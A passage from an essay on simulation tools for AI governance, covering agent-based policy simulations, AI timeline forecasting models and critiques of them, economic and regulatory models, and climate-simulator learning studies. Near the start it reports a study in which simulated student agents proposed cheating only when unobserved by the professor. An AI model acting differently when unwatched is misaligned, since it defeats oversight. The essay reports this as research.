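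Adding agents doesn't reduce this kind of error. If each agent is 19 points too sensitive to being watched, so is the average of ten thousand of them. Adding agents also doesn't help when they resemble one another too closely, as the evacuation official noticed. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) reports both problems in the development of war games for the CIA. In a trial run, AI assistants with personalities tailored to each player behaved surprisingly alike. A small model also kept drifting toward diplomatic negotiation when its assigned character called for something else, though a larger model did this less. Since the models in most of these tests were small or are now old, current ones may well play their roles better.

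The classroom experiment by Sreedhar and colleagues shows a different weakness. They simulated a professor and three students under lenient, medium and harsh rules on late homework, to see whether students would cheat. In a single room with the professor present, no student suggested cheating. When the researchers added a room that the professor couldn't enter, some did, most often when the rule was harsh and the students were under the most pressure. Sreedhar and colleagues concede that if every simulation needs an addition like this, it will show only the behaviour its builders already expect. They answer that private conversation is a general need, so any builder can provide for it from the start. That seems right, and a simulation of AI companies would be nearly useless without it.

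### Scoring simulations against real AI policies

Researchers can score a simulation against the recorded outcomes of real AI laws. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a review of 35 studies using language-model agents, 15 judged the agents only by whether their behaviour looked plausible. Le, Bui and colleagues collected 1,233 AI laws, rules and other policy documents, and had people code the outcomes of 679 cases. They then asked language models which of 34 kinds of actor, such as chipmakers or regulators, each policy affected, and whether it helped or harmed them.

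In this test, splitting the problem among agents lost information that conversation only partly restored. A single request to a model that saw the whole policy and all the actors scored 0.77 on whether each actor gained or lost, on a scale where 1 is perfect. When a separate agent represented each actor, the score fell to 0.65, and three rounds of conversation among the agents raised it only to 0.70. On whether a bill would pass, a model that read the bill scored 0.80, while a rule of thumb based only on where the bill came from scored 0.86. The model scored 0.89 once it also had a list of earlier events.

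Le and colleagues reply that separate agents show who bargains with whom, which a single forecast leaves out. In their simulation of the 2022 controls on chip exports to China, the US government's agent first proposed extending the limits to two downgraded chips, the A800 and H800. After hearing from the chipmakers' agent, it settled for a more finely adjusted threshold. The real government extended the limits to those chips in October 2023, so the conversation between the agents made this simulation less accurate.

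The researchers' test of alliances matters more for the choice between racing and slowing down. None of the 77 alliances the agents formed joined an American party with a Chinese one. When the researchers told the agents to seek partners from the other country, 37 of 72 alliances included both. A legislator trying to learn whether China would cooperate on a slowdown could get either answer, depending on one instruction she might never see.

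Training a small model on past policies and their effects raised its score from 0.60 to 0.72. This is the most promising answer to the validation problem, because it bases a simulated chipmaker on what chipmakers have done rather than on a stereotype. It works less well for situations with no precedent, such as a pause in AI development.

### Does a tool for discussion have to predict well?

Li and colleagues value *WhatIf* for helping officials state their assumptions, compare alternatives and notice what they had missed. They say it isn't meant to produce forecasts, and that its mistakes were useful too. When officials saw a simulated crowd flee a gunman in an orderly way, they explained how real crowds behave, which they might not otherwise have put into words.

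The case for simulated populations is convincing when they show a user a possibility that the user can check some other way. If a simulated company splits its training run to avoid a threshold in an aide's draft policy, the aide can read the draft and see whether it allows that. One agent in 200 doing this is enough to reveal the possible loophole, whether real companies would use it 1% or 30% of the time.

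This argument is less convincing when the user comes away with a number or a ranking. The officials were interested in the northwest exit because of a predicted 23% saving, and a prediction like that has to be roughly right to justify building anything. Discussion doesn't remove this need, because a group that talks about a wrong number may only become more confident in it.

Learning from a simulation's mistakes also requires people who can recognise them. The emergency officials had 3 to 18 years of experience, and they knew that frightened people don't wait for a consensus. Hardly anyone has comparable experience of how AI companies respond to a compute threshold, because the laws are so new. The aide might see nothing odd in 200 companies politely registering with the agency. But if the technician forgot to let the companies talk without an inspector listening, the aide could learn nothing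 about her bill from their good behaviour.

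## The case against: false precision and built-in assumptions

Sceptics think that every AI governance simulator has omissions like the technician's, which affect the result but don't appear on the screen, and that policymakers would struggle to notice them.

Simulators of AI governance have little data to draw on. METR's time horizon, the trend that the AI Futures Project relied on most, had 11 data points in the spring of 2025, and there is almost no record of how laws on the most capable AI models have worked. A model built on so little data still displays a date or a percentage, and people in a hurry treat these figures as facts. Users also see only the futures that the builder's equations allow.

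People can easily mistake what a simulator displays for fact. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, complain that in January 2026 four newspapers took the dates on the opening screen of the AI Futures Model for Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast, although a note in the corner explained that they came from Eli Lifland's settings. The papers also compared the year that the group had once called most likely with a new median, the date by which an event is as likely as not to have happened, which made the change look larger than it was. The group has since put Kokotajlo's settings on the opening screen. That prevents this mistake, but visitors who don't change the settings still see results based on one person's guesses.

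### Small changes, different futures

The usual defence against false precision is sensitivity analysis, which means changing a model's assumptions over plausible ranges to see which of its results survive. Even a tiny model can fail the test. In the capacity-and-limiter model, with the same starting values as before and regulation's rate k larger than capability's rate a, capability levels off at

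ceiling = k ÷ (k − a)

When a is 0.5, the ceiling is 6 at k = 0.6, 11 at k = 0.55 and 51 at k = 0.51, and there is no ceiling at k = 0.45. A user who believes k is between 0.45 and 0.55 therefore can't tell whether there is a ceiling.

Forecasting models use more data than this, but the dates they predict have also moved by years. The table gives two AI Futures Project members' median dates for AGI, which they now define as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

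| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022, first half for Kokotajlo, July for Lifland | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

Good forecasters revise their forecasts, and Lifland's early revisions came largely from seeing AI improve faster than he had expected. A more awkward revision came in December 2025, when a new model moved the forecast for a "superhuman coder", an AI that outperforms a company's best programmers, from January 2027 to December 2031. The earlier date came from the group's first model, with its middle settings and its faster growth curve. According to the AI Futures Project, new estimates for the settings explain about one of those five years, and slower projected growth in computing power and staff explains another.

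The remaining three came from rebuilding the model. The forecasters found they had left out diminishing returns, so an AI that doubled the speed of research would have doubled the pace of progress for ever. They also fixed a programming error, assumed less help from AI systems short of the superhuman coder, and added the computing power that experiments need. A user of the first version could have tried every setting without finding the missing diminishing returns, since the forecasters hadn't realised they were assuming there were none.

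Three months later, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved the dates the other way, bringing Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. New measurements account for some of this. But Kokotajlo had also been impressed by a new Anthropic model, and he lowered his estimate of how long a task an AI must be able to complete before it can replace a coding staff, from three years of work to one.

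In August 2026 the AI Futures Project conceded that the time-horizon method has "huge weaknesses", including that nobody knows which time horizon, if any, would be enough. It added two other methods, based on AI company revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers. All three gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for somewhat more confidence. The agreement is some evidence for those dates, but the same few people chose the settings for all three methods. They acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and Lifland looked at the results of a simplified version before choosing some of his settings.

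That simplified version has three settings, so anyone can test it by hand. Kokotajlo thinks AI now makes programmers twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that a company would rather lose its programmers than its AI once AI makes them 20 times as fast. The gain must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months. But estimates of today's speed-up range from 1.04, the low end of a METR study, to 4, from a survey of Anthropic's staff, and the wait ranges from 44 months to 13 accordingly. Today's speed-up ought to be the easiest of the three settings to estimate, because it describes the present.

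### A curve that always arrives

In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, went through the code of the first model. Its faster growth curve assumed that each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the next takes 4.05, the one after that about 3.6, and so on. However many doublings there are, they fit into

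4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

The time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, no matter how capable AI was at the start. A Reddit user ran the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The most likely year for the superhuman coder was still 2026, though the median was 2035.

The starting point has little effect on the result. Suppose an AI needs a horizon of ten working years, or 20,000 hours. The curve gets there in about 37 months from a starting horizon of 15 minutes, and in just under 45 months from 15 nanoseconds. Making the starting horizon sixty billion times shorter adds only about eight months, even before the model includes any speed-up from AI-assisted research.

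The past data couldn't show whether this curve was right. titotal fitted two formulas, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's measurements. Both matched closely, but one predicted an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. titotal then drew six curves, each defensible with a plausible story about which data points to ignore, but endorsed none of them. On these curves, the superhuman coder arrives anywhere from 2026 to never.

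The written account also gave readers the wrong idea of what drove the results. It described fitting a curve to scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but the simulation used dates that each forecaster had entered directly. Lifland answered that the curve had "informed" the estimates. After finding those estimates in one of the group's tables, titotal withdrew the claim that the account was false but still thought it misled readers. A policymaker moving the sliders could not have known that the sliders weren't connected to the RE-Bench data.

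Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before it appeared. He agreed to remove one argument, which pointed in the opposite direction to the one intended, and accepted that a widely shared graph did not represent the model's actual runs. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomes the substance of the critique but argues that titotal in several places demands too close a match with past data. That objection has some force, since a model can miss an early data point and still be useful for the next few years, but it doesn't justify a curve whose endpoint hardly depends on the data.

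### A result that survives every slider

GATE, Epoch AI's model of AI and the world economy, has nearly the opposite problem. Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that its main finding is very hard to get rid of. With default settings, the world economy can grow more than 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% a year, which economists in this debate call explosive, requires AI that can do roughly 50 to 70% of tasks. The economist Daron Acemoglu, by comparison, expects AI to add less than 2% to American output over ten years.

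The result is so firm partly because AI workers are much easier to multiply than human ones. A country might double its chips in a year, but not its workforce. The other reason is GATE's formula. In the extreme case, it multiplies output by 1 ÷ (1 − share automated), so going from 30% to 40% automation raises output by a sixth. If that step takes a year, the economy grows by 17% while people still do most of the work.

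Potlogea and Ho thought the defaults were far too aggressive and slowed growth by using the model's three optional parts, which cover investors' doubts, displaced workers and shared research benefits. With all three on, the economy still grows by 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, about as fast as East Asian economies at their peak, and growth still becomes explosive around full automation.

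This result would count as robust in a sensitivity analysis, since it doesn't depend on one doubtful number. But every run shares the same structure. GATE leaves out the years that firms take to adopt a technology, the robots needed for manual work, and companies with the power to hold back supply, and users can't add these with the sliders.

One of GATE's results also suggests that the model's structure is wrong somewhere. GATE calculates that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about 24% of its total output. Two of the brakes reduce this only to about 15%, still far more than the world spent. Potlogea and Ho suggest that investors may be spending too little, but also that the model may be wrong in ways investors can see. Given the size of the gap, the second explanation seems more likely to me.

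 A climate model that misjudged this year's emissions by as much would soon lose its users.

Adding more factors that slow growth until the numbers look sensible doesn't solve the problem because, as Potlogea and Ho point out, the modellers may be forcing the answer they want. Potlogea and Ho note that critics attack GATE from both sides, with some AI researchers finding it much too cautious, and they recommend moderate confidence in rapid growth. That is reasonable advice, though criticism from both sides doesn't show that the truth lies in between.

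### Who a rule applies to

Leaving something out of a simulator can reverse the lesson it teaches, as well as make its forecasts too high or too low. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. Both can pay to make the product safer, and they share the revenue. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either company or for both.

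A simplified version with invented numbers shows what goes wrong. The finished product's safety is the sum of the two companies' contributions. Each company earns 1 for every unit of the product's safety and pays the square of its own contribution. Without a rule, each does best by contributing 0.5. The product's safety is then 1, and each company's profit is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

Now the regulator requires the specialist to deliver a product with a safety of at least 0.9, which is below the 1 that the market already provides. The developer can contribute nothing, knowing that the specialist will have to do all the work to comply. The developer's profit rises to 0.9, the specialist's falls to 0.09, and the product becomes less safe than without the rule.

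| Minimum safety | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 for the specialist | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 for the developer | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| 0.6 for the developer, 1.2 for the specialist | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

In the last row, the product is safer and both companies earn more than they did without regulation. Each company's spending on safety also increases the other's earnings, but neither considers this when deciding alone how much to spend. Regulating both companies commits them to spending more.

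Laufer and colleagues find that the backfiring effect occurs under a wide range of conditions, provided that the developer would have spent something on safety anyway and the specialist was making a profit. In their example, with one developer and three specialists, a rule for the specialists alone lowers safety in two of the three uses. These results come from a theoretical model in which penalties are strict and nobody escapes them, and they don't establish that any existing law has had this effect.

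The aide's bill regulates developers, so she has little reason to fear the effect. But suppose a lobbyist offers an amendment that moves the duties, at a lower standard, to the companies that adapt the models. On a simulator with one slider for the strictness of regulation, the amendment would look like a milder version of her bill. The model for pausing AI has the same flaw, because regulation in it slows AI down and never makes a product less safe. A simulator needs at least two kinds of company for users to discover that whether regulation makes products more or less safe depends on who is regulated.

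### What the builders left out

The Technology Future Index is an online dashboard built to counter pessimistic scenarios such as *AI 2027*. A user starts from one of four futures (Walled Gardens, Open Frontiers, State Machine or Wild West), then adjusts sliders for regulation, control and the speed of technological change to see the projected results. According to its introduction, the dashboard will help users grasp the enormous growth and benefits that faster technology brings. Users can therefore explore how large the benefits are and who controls the technology, but the dashboard has a built-in answer to the question *AI 2027* raises, whether moving fast could end in disaster.

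The AI Governance Strategy Builder is a browser game that lets players choose their own starting assumption about AI risk. Its creator collected governance proposals, sorted them into four categories and had an AI coding tool turn the list into a game. Players can start from the belief that superhuman AI will kill everyone, which tends to lead to a global moratorium, or that things will probably work out, which leads to leaving companies alone. They then pick policies, which use up money and political capital. One player reported much better results than another after choosing a moderate level of commitment and using all the political capital and $124 billion.

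Making the starting belief a lever is a good design choice that other builders could copy. But the game leaves out time, so a player can't pass a weak law this year and strengthen it after an accident, which is the sequence the model for pausing AI is about. The creator would like to make a version that follows an AI race month by month, and admits that the present one captures hardly any of the real difficulties of AI governance.

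That model leaves out the downsides of a pause. If a pause delayed a useful medicine, no quantity in the loops its builders describe would fall. The omission is understandable, since they made the model partly for campaigners, but a committee that used it alone would see the benefits of slowing down and miss the harms.

Academic models also have built-in biases. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a model that runs in a web browser. In its model, three companies go from automated programming to AI that surpasses human scientists. Finishing early improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize, but all three share the risk of a catastrophe. If they race, they finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common speed limit extends the period to 69 months and cuts the risk to about 4%.

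Several of those figures are inputs rather than results. The 18 months, the 75% and the number of companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which Gan describes as a set of judgements. Gan also set how strongly the companies wanted to win so that they would race at the speed he had assumed. Someone who found 18 months in both places might think two teams reached it independently.

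Gan acknowledges this and shows where the model breaks down. If the period lasts less than about 13 months at full speed, or the risk at full speed is below about 12%, the model can't reproduce the assumed race, however strong the desire to win. He also says that the speed limit ignores what customers lose by waiting and the harm a catastrophe does to anyone besides the companies, and that the model assumes the danger ends when the period does. GATE errs in the opposite direction because its planner counts consumption but not catastrophe. A legislator who used only GATE would tend to conclude that caps do a lot of economic harm, while one who used only Gan's page would tend to conclude that they do little.

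### Visible assumptions

The builders' best reply is that every policy argument contains assumptions, and a published model at least lets others examine and challenge them. An adviser who believes that AI will automate coding by 2028 may also be ignoring diminishing returns, but others can't test the adviser's intuition by changing its inputs, as they can with a model. titotal could find the faults in the first AI Futures model because the code was public, and the later versions are better partly because people criticised it.

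Specific claims also let forecasters check themselves. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland says his group wrote the AI 2027 scenario because it knew of no good ones that tried to play events all the way through. The group has since graded the scenario, and estimates that reality has moved at 70 to 90% of its pace. It also reports a clear miss on China, which has not pooled its AI companies into one national effort as the scenario expected. Governance models have no comparable record yet, because few of their predictions can be checked so far.

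This defence works best when someone with the right skills has time to check the code. titotal needed a physicist's training and a great deal of spare time to review a program of about 300 lines, and the critique was almost as long as the document it criticised. *The practical value of flawed models* describes a more typical user. Its author looked at the same code and set the probability of the suspicious growth curve to about zero, but missed many of the other problems titotal found. A legislative office would probably find even fewer of them.

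Builders also reply that users can enter their own numbers. That helps when a disagreement is about a number and the user has a view on it. For example, switching the December 2025 model to steady growth in time horizons, with Kokotajlo's other settings unchanged, delays the forecast date for automated coding by five years, to 2034. This shows the user how much the forecast depends on that one assumption. But hardly any legislators have a view on how fast research ideas get harder to find, so they will leave that slider at its default.

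### Policies that hold across many models

titotal ends by advising people to look for plans "robust to extreme uncertainty" in how AI develops. A family of methods called decision-making under deep uncertainty tries to do this systematically. Deep uncertainty means that the experts can't agree on how the system works or how likely the possible futures are. The analyst sorts the problem into the things nobody controls, the levers a policymaker does control, the relationships between them, and the results people care about. A computer then runs each policy through thousands of combinations of assumptions. Instead of asking which policy is best in the likeliest future, the analyst looks for one that does tolerably well in most of them, and for the conditions under which it fails.

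The aide's threshold is a small example. As before, a dangerous ability takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP this year and less every year after. She doesn't know how fast the requirement will fall, so she tries three rates. The table shows how long each rule covers a model with that ability.

| Rule | Requirement halves each year | Falls to a third | Falls to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10²⁶ | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
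| Fixed at 10²⁵ | 4 years | 3 years | 2 years |
| Starts at 10²⁶, falls to a third each year | No end | No end | 1 year |
| Starts at 10²⁵, falls to a third each year | No end | No end | 3 years |

If she were sure of the middle column, she would choose the third rule, which covers the dangerous models for good and burdens the fewest companies. But if algorithms improve faster, as in the last column, that rule fails after a year. The fourth rule never does worse than any other, but it covers many more harmless models. Even the third rule becomes wasteful if the compute needed to train a dangerous model only halves each year, since after three years the rule would cover models trained with a quarter of that compute.

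Analysts who use these methods often recommend an adaptive rule. The bill could start with a threshold of 10²⁶ and order the agency to lower it whenever tests find the dangerous ability in a smaller model. Nobody would have to guess the rate of progress in advance, but the tests would need funding, and the agency would have to act on the results quickly.

The method deals well with fragile numbers but less well with faulty model structure, because it can test a policy only against the models the analyst includes. Every column of the aide's table assumes that more compute means more danger, so the table can't show that a small model trained for biology might be the real threat. Someone has to add a model in which compute matters less, and another in which companies shift work onto one another, as in the backfiring example. Proposals to apply these methods to AI governance are still sketches,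 and few legislatures could pay for several models of one bill. A cheaper approach is to test a bill in tools whose builders disagree, such as GATE and Gan's page, and to be suspicious of any conclusion that appears in only one.

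## Do users understand more afterwards?

Comparing tools whose builders disagree helps legislators only if they understand what each tool shows. Researchers have tested whether people understand more after using climate and energy simulators, usually by giving them the same survey before and after a session. The evidence for the AI exercises described so far is weaker, though the facilitators of Intelligence Rising have announced a study with surveys and interviews. All the measurements below therefore concern climate or energy and apply to AI governance only by analogy.

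Surveys of this kind can detect changes in knowledge, confidence, feeling and intention. Suppose the state senator's aide spends an afternoon with a simulator of chip limits. Afterwards she may understand why a limit that halves the growth of hardware doesn't double the wait for more capable AI. She may also feel surer of her own judgement, worry more about the AI race, or intend to speak up for chip limits at the next committee meeting. These changes can occur separately, so she could leave worried, sure of herself and ready to act while still believing that the limit doubles the wait.

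### Half still got it wrong

World Climate works much like the Climate Action Simulation, except that participants represent countries or blocs and the facilitator uses the older simulator C-ROADS. *Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action* (Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues, 2018) covers 39 sessions with 2,042 participants in eight countries. The sessions lasted an hour and a half to three hours. Participants included pupils at a New Jersey middle school, executives taking an MBA and members of a federation of garden clubs.

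Participants did worst on how carbon dioxide accumulates. The share who showed that they understood it rose from 33% before the session to 50% afterwards, which is a real achievement with an idea that many highly educated adults get wrong. But half still didn't understand it, even though participants had typically watched carbon dioxide keep rising after their own pledges cut emissions, and had heard a facilitator compare the atmosphere to a bath. A legislator needs the same idea to see why a cap on new open-weight models doesn't reduce the number already in circulation, and she would have an even chance of missing it.

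The table gives the main results, with every score on a scale from 0 to 1.

| What the researchers measured | Kind of outcome | Before | After | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How carbon dioxide accumulates | Knowledge | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| That humans cause climate change | Knowledge | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.27 |
| What climate change does | Knowledge | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.35 |
| Urgency | Feeling | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
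| Hope, including feeling empowered | Feeling and confidence | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Plans to act or talk about the issue | Intention | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.28 |

The effect size, Cohen's d, is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. For accumulation, it is 0.17 ÷ 0.485, or 0.35. It is the same for knowledge of what climate change does, although that score rose by only about four points out of a hundred. Nearly everyone already scored high on that measure, so the spread was small, which made the effect size larger. The equal effect sizes therefore don't mean that participants learned the same amount about both.

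The researchers had no comparison group, and two hours of almost any activity about climate change might raise these scores. They suggest comparing World Climate with ordinary teaching next, and acknowledge that the first survey may have primed people to notice the answers during the session.

Only 42% of participants returned a pair of surveys complete enough to use, and in one session 12% did. Those who completed both were better educated, knew more about the effects of climate change and already intended to do more about it than those who didn't. The results changed little when the researchers left out the sessions with the fewest usable surveys, and people who had to attend as part of an unrelated course gained as much as volunteers did. These are good checks, but they can't show what the people who left the second survey blank had learned.

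Rooney-Varga and colleagues also report that participants who started with the least sense of urgency gained the most. The lowest third's score rose from 0.59 to 0.69, an effect size of 0.86, while the top third did not gain at all. They conclude that the simulation works for people who begin with little knowledge or concern. Some of that rise would probably have happened anyway, because a person who scores unusually low one day, perhaps after answering in a hurry, tends to score closer to the average the next time. If two urgency surveys with nothing between them had a correlation of 0.8, the lowest third would rise from 0.59 to 0.62. The average rise across all participants accounts for another 0.05, which leaves about 0.02 as an extra gain for those who started low.

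### Learning what the model shows

World Climate's participants were mainly students. In *Interactive simulation with En-ROADS spurs climate action among decision-makers*, Rooney-Varga, Cheney and colleagues (2026) studied a group much closer to the aide's senator. The 949 participants, in 37 sessions, included state representatives, foreign service officers and executives in technology, energy and finance, according to UMass Lowell (2026), the lead author's university. About 290 people, a little under a third, filled in matching surveys before and after, and the researchers interviewed 42.

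To test their knowledge, participants were given a list of nine climate policies and asked to choose up to three that would be most effective. After the session, the share choosing a carbon price rose by about 30 percentage points, and the share choosing planting trees fell by about 30. More people also chose cutting methane and making buildings more efficient. These changes are substantial for sessions that mostly lasted one to two hours, but the rise and the fall are partly the same change, because anyone who had already chosen three policies had to drop one to add a carbon price.

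The survey counts answers as improvements when they match what users see when they move the sliders in En-ROADS, so in effect it measures agreement with the simulator. That is a reasonable test of knowledge in climate policy, where the developers have checked the model against historical data and larger models. A similar test in AI governance would not have those checks behind it. Somebody who had learned about caps on training from GATE might pass a test that GATE's builders wrote and fail one based on Gan's model of the AI race.

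The researchers compared participants with their own earlier answers, so, as with World Climate, something other than the session could explain the gains. Members of the project team led most of the sessions, and several of the researchers come from the organisations that developed En-ROADS. People who know a tool that well are probably its best facilitators, but a committee deciding whether to buy such sessions would want results from facilitators and evaluators with no stake in the tool. Busy officials who got nothing from the session may also have been the least likely to fill in the second survey, which would make the average gain look larger than it was.

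In interviews, many participants said the interactive features made the climate and energy systems easier to grasp than other ways of learning did. About a quarter of interviewees described their exchanges with other participants as important to what they learned, according to UMass Lowell. That fits the argument for role-play, but someone using the same simulator alone might learn less.

### Confidence

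Participants in the En-ROADS sessions also reported feeling more able to contribute to climate solutions. On a question with four possible answers, from "not at all empowered" to "very empowered", the average rose by about a sixth of a step. The personal importance of climate change to them rose by only about three hundredths of a step, though people who agree to attend a climate workshop probably already think the issue is important. Rooney-Varga and colleagues describe both increases as statistically significant, which means that chance alone is unlikely to explain them, not that they are large.

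A Swiss experiment provides a stricter test because its researchers randomly decided when participants were invited to play. *Ensured Energy* (Simpson, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes an online game in which the player manages Switzerland's energy system for ten turns, covering 30 years. Each turn, the player has to supply enough energy for summer and winter by building power plants, importing energy or proposing policies that may fail to win acceptance. The researchers wrote to 6,000 randomly chosen residents, of whom 2,029 completed the first part of a survey, and randomly split 2,024 of these into two groups. They invited one group to play in the middle of the survey and the other only at the end, so the second group's answers show what people think without having played.

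In *When citizens and researchers learn from a serious game*, Brückmann, El-Ajou and Stadelmann-Steffen (2026) analysed the results of their pre-registered experiment, meaning they had published the plan in advance so that nobody could choose the analysis to suit the outcome. They found no significant overall change in support for energy policies or in efficacy, the belief that one can bring about a result. Simpson and colleagues add that there was no significant overall change in people's faith in either their own or society's ability to advance the energy transition.

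One reason may be that most people hardly played. Across both groups, 1,453 people opened the game, 542 finished at least one round and 354 reached the last. Some tried to open it on phones, where it didn't work. Only about a quarter of the group invited mid-survey played most of the game. In that group 751 people finished the survey, as did 1,007 in the other, which gave a simple comparison a good chance of detecting an average difference of about 0.14. But if no more than a third of the 751 really played, the game would have had to change those players by at least 0.4 for the comparison to detect it, which is more than any change in World Climate.

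The two groups also finished the survey at different rates. If chance split the 2,024 people about evenly, roughly a quarter of those invited to play never finished it, whereas almost everyone in the other group did. The groups were alike when the researchers formed them, but the people who finished may not have been. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that playing such a game doesn't increase confidence. It is better evidence that sending people a link to a game achieves little, and many offices would receive an AI playground as a link.

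People who played at least seven rounds had a median age of 40, compared with 51 for the rest. They were also somewhat more concerned about climate change and more likely to see energy policy as a priority. Simpson and colleagues conclude that their game probably failed to reach those who would have gained most from it. A simulator for legislators faces the same problem unless someone schedules a session for the committee.

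In an experiment with 271 laypeople in Germany, people who used En-ROADS, without detailed support, became more confident that they could evaluate policies with the help of such tools. Comparison with a control group suggested that they also changed their views on how effective measures such as carbon pricing are.

Such confidence is welcome only if the person is right. An aide who is sure of a wrong answer won't ask an expert before the committee votes, as she would if she knew she was guessing. A survey can detect this problem by asking people how sure they are of each answer and comparing that with how often they are right. A group that is 80% sure on average but right half the time is overconfident.

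The way a simulator displays its results could affect knowledge and confidence differently. Researchers have begun to test this with En-ROADS. MIT Sloan's *En-ROADS and C-ROADS in the Literature* lists a 2026 preprint in which Fischer and colleagues compare the effects of graph-based and animated versions on learning, motivation and metacognition, which is people's awareness of their own understanding. An animation of a filling tank may feel clearer than two lines on a graph, and people can mistake that ease for understanding. A graph also shows the whole history at once, while someone watching an animation has to remember how full the tank was earlier.

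*Comparison of graph and animation* (Zhuang and Liu, 2022) reviews a long-running debate over whether still or animated graphics teach better and finds that studies contradict one another, so a builder of an AI simulator would have to try both on the same users. In the capacity-and-limiter model, for example, the lesson is that capacity levels off only if new limits form faster than capacity accelerates. On a graph, users can see the gap between the two lines close or widen, but they may remember only how high the lines went.

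### Does more urgency count as learning?

Urgency had the largest effect size in World Climate. Participants whose sense of urgency rose more also reported a larger rise in their intention to act and a stronger desire to learn. The standardised coefficient between urgency and intention was 0.34, so people whose urgency rose by one standard deviation more than average tended to be about a third of a standard deviation above average in intention. Gains in hope were also associated with intention, though less strongly. Gains in knowledge were not associated with intention once the researchers controlled for feelings.

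Rooney-Varga and colleagues take this as evidence against the "information deficit" theory that people fail to act mainly because they lack facts. But their study can't establish that urgency causes intention, because everyone answered both sets of questions on the same survey, and people who enjoyed the session may have given higher ratings throughout.

The urgency can still be a sign of learning, since someone who understands how carbon dioxide accumulates has good reason to worry more about delay. The World Climate researchers also speculate that participants accept the frightening results because they follow from their own decisions, whereas a frightening lecture might have made them defensive. The strongest evidence in the researchers' favour comes from American participants who opposed government regulation of markets. Their share of right answers on accumulation rose from 30% to 52%,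 and their urgency rose as well. A tool that only rallied people who already agreed with it would not have had this effect. Supporters of regulation went from 50% to 64%, so the gap between the groups narrowed from 20 points to 12. The researchers report no statistically significant difference afterwards, but they used a very strict threshold because they ran 104 tests, and a real 12-point gap could easily fail to meet it.

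Participants who learned more about accumulation or the human causes of climate change did not feel more urgency. Only knowledge of the effects of climate change was associated with urgency. The participants who became most alarmed were therefore not especially likely to have understood why delay is harmful, and some of the alarm may have come from the maps of flooded coasts, the time pressure and being around other worried people.

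The same doubt applies, less strongly, to the Swiss game. Brückmann and colleagues found that playing didn't change overall support for policies, but it did shift support for expanding specific energy sources in the direction the game implied. The builders had decided how much a new plant adds to each source and how likely each policy is to win acceptance, and players can't build new nuclear reactors because Switzerland has decided against them. Players who come to favour the sources that do well under those rules have certainly learned the rules, but how much they have learned about Switzerland depends on how accurate the rules are. The builders calibrated the model to official energy statistics, and AI governance has no equivalent data.

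This matters more for AI than for climate. Climate scientists broadly agree that people underestimate the problem, so a session that makes nearly everyone more worried moves them toward the evidence. Experts on AI disagree about how large the dangers are. If a simulator leaves every legislator more alarmed about an AI race, or less alarmed, its builders have taken a side, even if they didn't intend to.

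A builder could test this by giving two groups the same simulator with different assumptions. In one version, algorithms improve quickly and a compute threshold stops working within a year, while in the other they improve slowly and the threshold lasts a decade. If users respond to the model's results, the first group should leave more worried about the threshold than the second. If both leave equally worried, the worry probably came from the drama of the session or the facilitator's manner.

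Intention to act is an even worse measure of teaching. If a legislator learns from the model of developers and specialists that a weak rule for specialists alone can make products less safe, she should become less willing to vote for such a rule. A survey that counts a stronger intention to act as success would record this as a failure. Acceptance of a policy is a poor measure for the same reason. MIT Sloan lists a 2026 paper by Lenk-Ostendorf and colleagues that compares how simulation and text affect people's acceptance of climate policy. AI governance needs a similar comparison between simulation and a cheaper way of informing people, but one that measures understanding.

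### A trial for AI governance

Such a trial could take each participant 90 minutes. Researchers would recruit legislative staff and agency officials and randomly assign them to a simulator session or a briefing of the same length. The same people should lead both, and the briefing should include every number the simulator shows, since otherwise the trial would only show that people remember what they were told. The briefing should also allow time for questions and argument, because a simulator may do better than a dull lecture only because the lecture is dull.

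Someone other than the simulator's builders should write the questions and keep them from the session leaders. Experts dispute the facts about AI, so each question has to state its assumptions, and the test is whether people can reason from them. One question for each of the three tradeoffs shows how this would work:

- A dangerous ability takes 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP this year, and the requirement halves every year. For how long does a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP cover a model trained with just enough compute to have it? (A little over two and a half years.)
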